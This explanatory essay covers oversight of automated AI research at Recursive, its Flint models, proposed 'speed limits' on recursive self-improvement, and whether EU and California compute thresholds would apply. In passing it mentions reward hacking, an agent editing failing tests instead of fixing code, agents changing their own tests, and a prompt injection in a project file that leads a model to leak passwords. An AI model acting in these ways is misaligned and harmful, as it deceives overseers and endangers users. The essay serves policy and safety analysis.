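Repeated testing can stop flaws from accumulating, but only if the tests differ. Suppose each generation's tests have a 70% chance of catching a certain flaw. If the tests are independent, the flaw has a 2.7% chance of surviving three generations (0.3³). If the developers run the same tests each time, the chance stays at 30%, because a flaw that gets through once will get through every time. Adding a new test or an outside tester therefore helps more than rerunning the old tests.

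### How much time people have to notice

The Transformers bug lasted longer than the gap between Flint and Flint 1.1, which was about six weeks at most. If a company used each model to build the next at that pace, it could carry a similar bug into the next version before anyone found it.

Dario Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating AI's growing part in research as proof of a self-sustaining process, and asks anyone who claims there is such a process to specify how much people are involved, and at which points. Training a large model takes weeks regardless of who designed it, and people can use that time to test earlier versions.

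AI can speed up the checking too, but somebody has to prioritize it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. According to The Straits Times, the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. So many fixes suggest that extra time is useful, and that a leading laboratory had left a lot of security work undone while it was moving faster.

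### What Recursive has published about oversight

Recursive has published more about catching reward hacks than about safety. It screened its June results for them, and in one of Flint's benchmarks it counted solutions found online as failures. Both measures help keep scores accurate. In the Flint announcement, Recursive describes a system that automates "the full research loop", including the decision about what to try next, but doesn't say which steps, if any, need a person's approval.

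According to Local Model Watch, the model card for Flint 1.1 makes developers who connect the model to tools responsible for limiting its permissions and what it can run. This is sensible, because a coding agent with access to a whole laptop can delete much more than the project it is working on. The summary of the card lists scores for coding, tool use, web research and following instructions, but no safety evaluation.

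Testers could check whether a model like Flint will write malicious software when asked, or send the user's passwords to a stranger when an instruction hidden in a project file tells it to. They could also check whether it edits a failing test instead of repairing the code.

Other developers have done more safety testing before a release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own evaluations across many kinds of harm, had four independent organizations test the models, and fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Microsoft AI (2026) lists safety tests, along with data pipelines and rewards, as parts of its "hill-climbing machine", so the tests belong to the same process that improves the model.

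Thinking Machines asked whether its models would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Flint might easily pass that test, since much larger models are already free to download, but a good result is more convincing when the developer publishes it.

Outsiders know even less about the safety of the Eureka Machine. In its account of building Flint, Recursive doesn't say whether the agents had internet access, who could stop them, or how many of their changes a person read. Without those details, outsiders would have little basis for trusting a commitment to safe self-improvement.

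### Proposals to slow AI-driven development

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

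Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and control over the general pace of progress. Under the speed limit, laboratories would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would deprive people of AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead.

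Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A wait delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, the lost time is:

delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
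| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly better at research, and much more when progress is accelerating. This suits its purpose, but it can delay each generation by no more than the length of the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days inadequate and considers a case in which dangerous AI is six generations away, where Anthropic's waits would add at most 84 days in total. Häggström wants development to stop instead.

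Fourteen days is also a short time to find flaws. The Transformers bug would have remained for more than a month after such a wait ended, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would have been about long enough. Amodei calls Anthropic's wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

Some critics also distrust the plan's source. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge fits audits and resident evaluators better than it fits a wait that applies only to the most advanced models. Audits and evaluators would burden a company with 30 employees much more than Anthropic, while the wait would mainly slow the leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous, but questions whether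 the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company he thinks is winning the race.

OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on ability rather than speed. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

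perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan works for a rival, but the results for Flint 1.1 give his first point some support. That version's gains came from new post-training, which usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A model could therefore become a much better agent while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse.

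### Whether such rules would reach Flint

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies partly on how much computation went into training a model. At six operations per active parameter for each token, as in the earlier estimate, Flint's total depends on how many training tokens we assume:

| Assumed training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² |
| 20 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
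| 40 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |

Twenty trillion training tokens is a plausible middle value for a recent model of this size. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model that can generate text as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Flint would pass that threshold at 6.7 trillion tokens, so it is probably a general-purpose model. Its developer would then need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The EU AI Act exempts many open-source models from its other documentation duties.

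The stricter rules, which include testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Flint would have needed 667 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, 33 times the assumed number. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category because of the model's abilities, but it would have little reason to choose Flint. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times the estimate for Flint.

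As training methods improve, more capable models fall below these thresholds. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that predicts text as well as DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the training computation. It needed about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly half of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. The company then trained a model with ten times as much computation, still about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and it beat every publicly available base model on the company's own prediction tests. Good prediction doesn't guarantee good coding, but much better models can clearly now stay under the limit that lawmakers set in 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard.

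Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's limits wouldn't affect Flint either, since it is nowhere near the most capable model.

### A small model from a large research system

A rule aimed at large models could easily miss a company whose research system is much more powerful than anything it releases. Recursive's agreement with Amazon is worth $410 million over several years. If all of that paid for H100 chips at an assumed $3 an hour, it would buy about 137 million hours. At 400 trillion operations per second, the total is:

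137 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than 600 times the estimate for Flint and 20 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the threshold applies to each model separately, so Recursive could use all of that compute to run agents and train thousands of small models without any model coming close to the threshold. The AI Act's introductory text counts compute for work meant to improve a model's abilities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, but doesn't mention experiments on trial models that the developer throws away.

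A waiting period would have a similar gap if it covered only a laboratory's own staff. Anthropic's promise restricts its own research, so if Anthropic sold access to a new model during the 14 days, another company's agents could use the model to develop AI before Anthropic's could. The Eureka Machine seems likely to run on outside models, and if it does, a waiting period would apply to it only if the rule also covered customers.

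One alternative is to regulate the research process. Clark lists ways to monitor AI companies that don't depend on counting operations, including reports on specific abilities, laboratory inspections, whistleblower protection, and auditors who work inside the laboratories. Amodei's resident evaluators are a version of such auditors, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. They could examine how much of the research AI leads, what the agents can access, and who can change the tests.

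A law on automated AI research would need a minimum size. Karpathy's autoresearch loop runs on a single chip, so a law that covered all such research would require inspecting a student running it overnight. A threshold based on the total computing a company uses for automated research would exclude the student and could cover Recursive. It would also cover a lot of harmless work, such as searching for faster laptop kernels, so it would make more sense as a trigger for inspection than as a ban.

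### What open weights change

Anyone can examine Flint, run safety tests on it and publish the results without Recursive's permission. Anyone can also retrain it, including to remove any refusals it has learned. Recursive can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded or see what they do with them. No one could enforce a waiting period before the model is used for AI research, because people could start on the day of its release.

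The EU's rules apply to few people who modify Flint. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Flint, that would be about 10²³ operations, or roughly 70,000 hours on an H100, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

Recursive hasn't released the Eureka Machine, its system for building AI. This may well be the safer choice, since it prevents careless or malicious people from using the system, but it also means outsiders can't study the part of Recursive's work that raises the harder questions about control. An evaluator inside the company could read the agents' logs, see which of their proposals people had rejected, and check whether the agents had ever changed their own tests.
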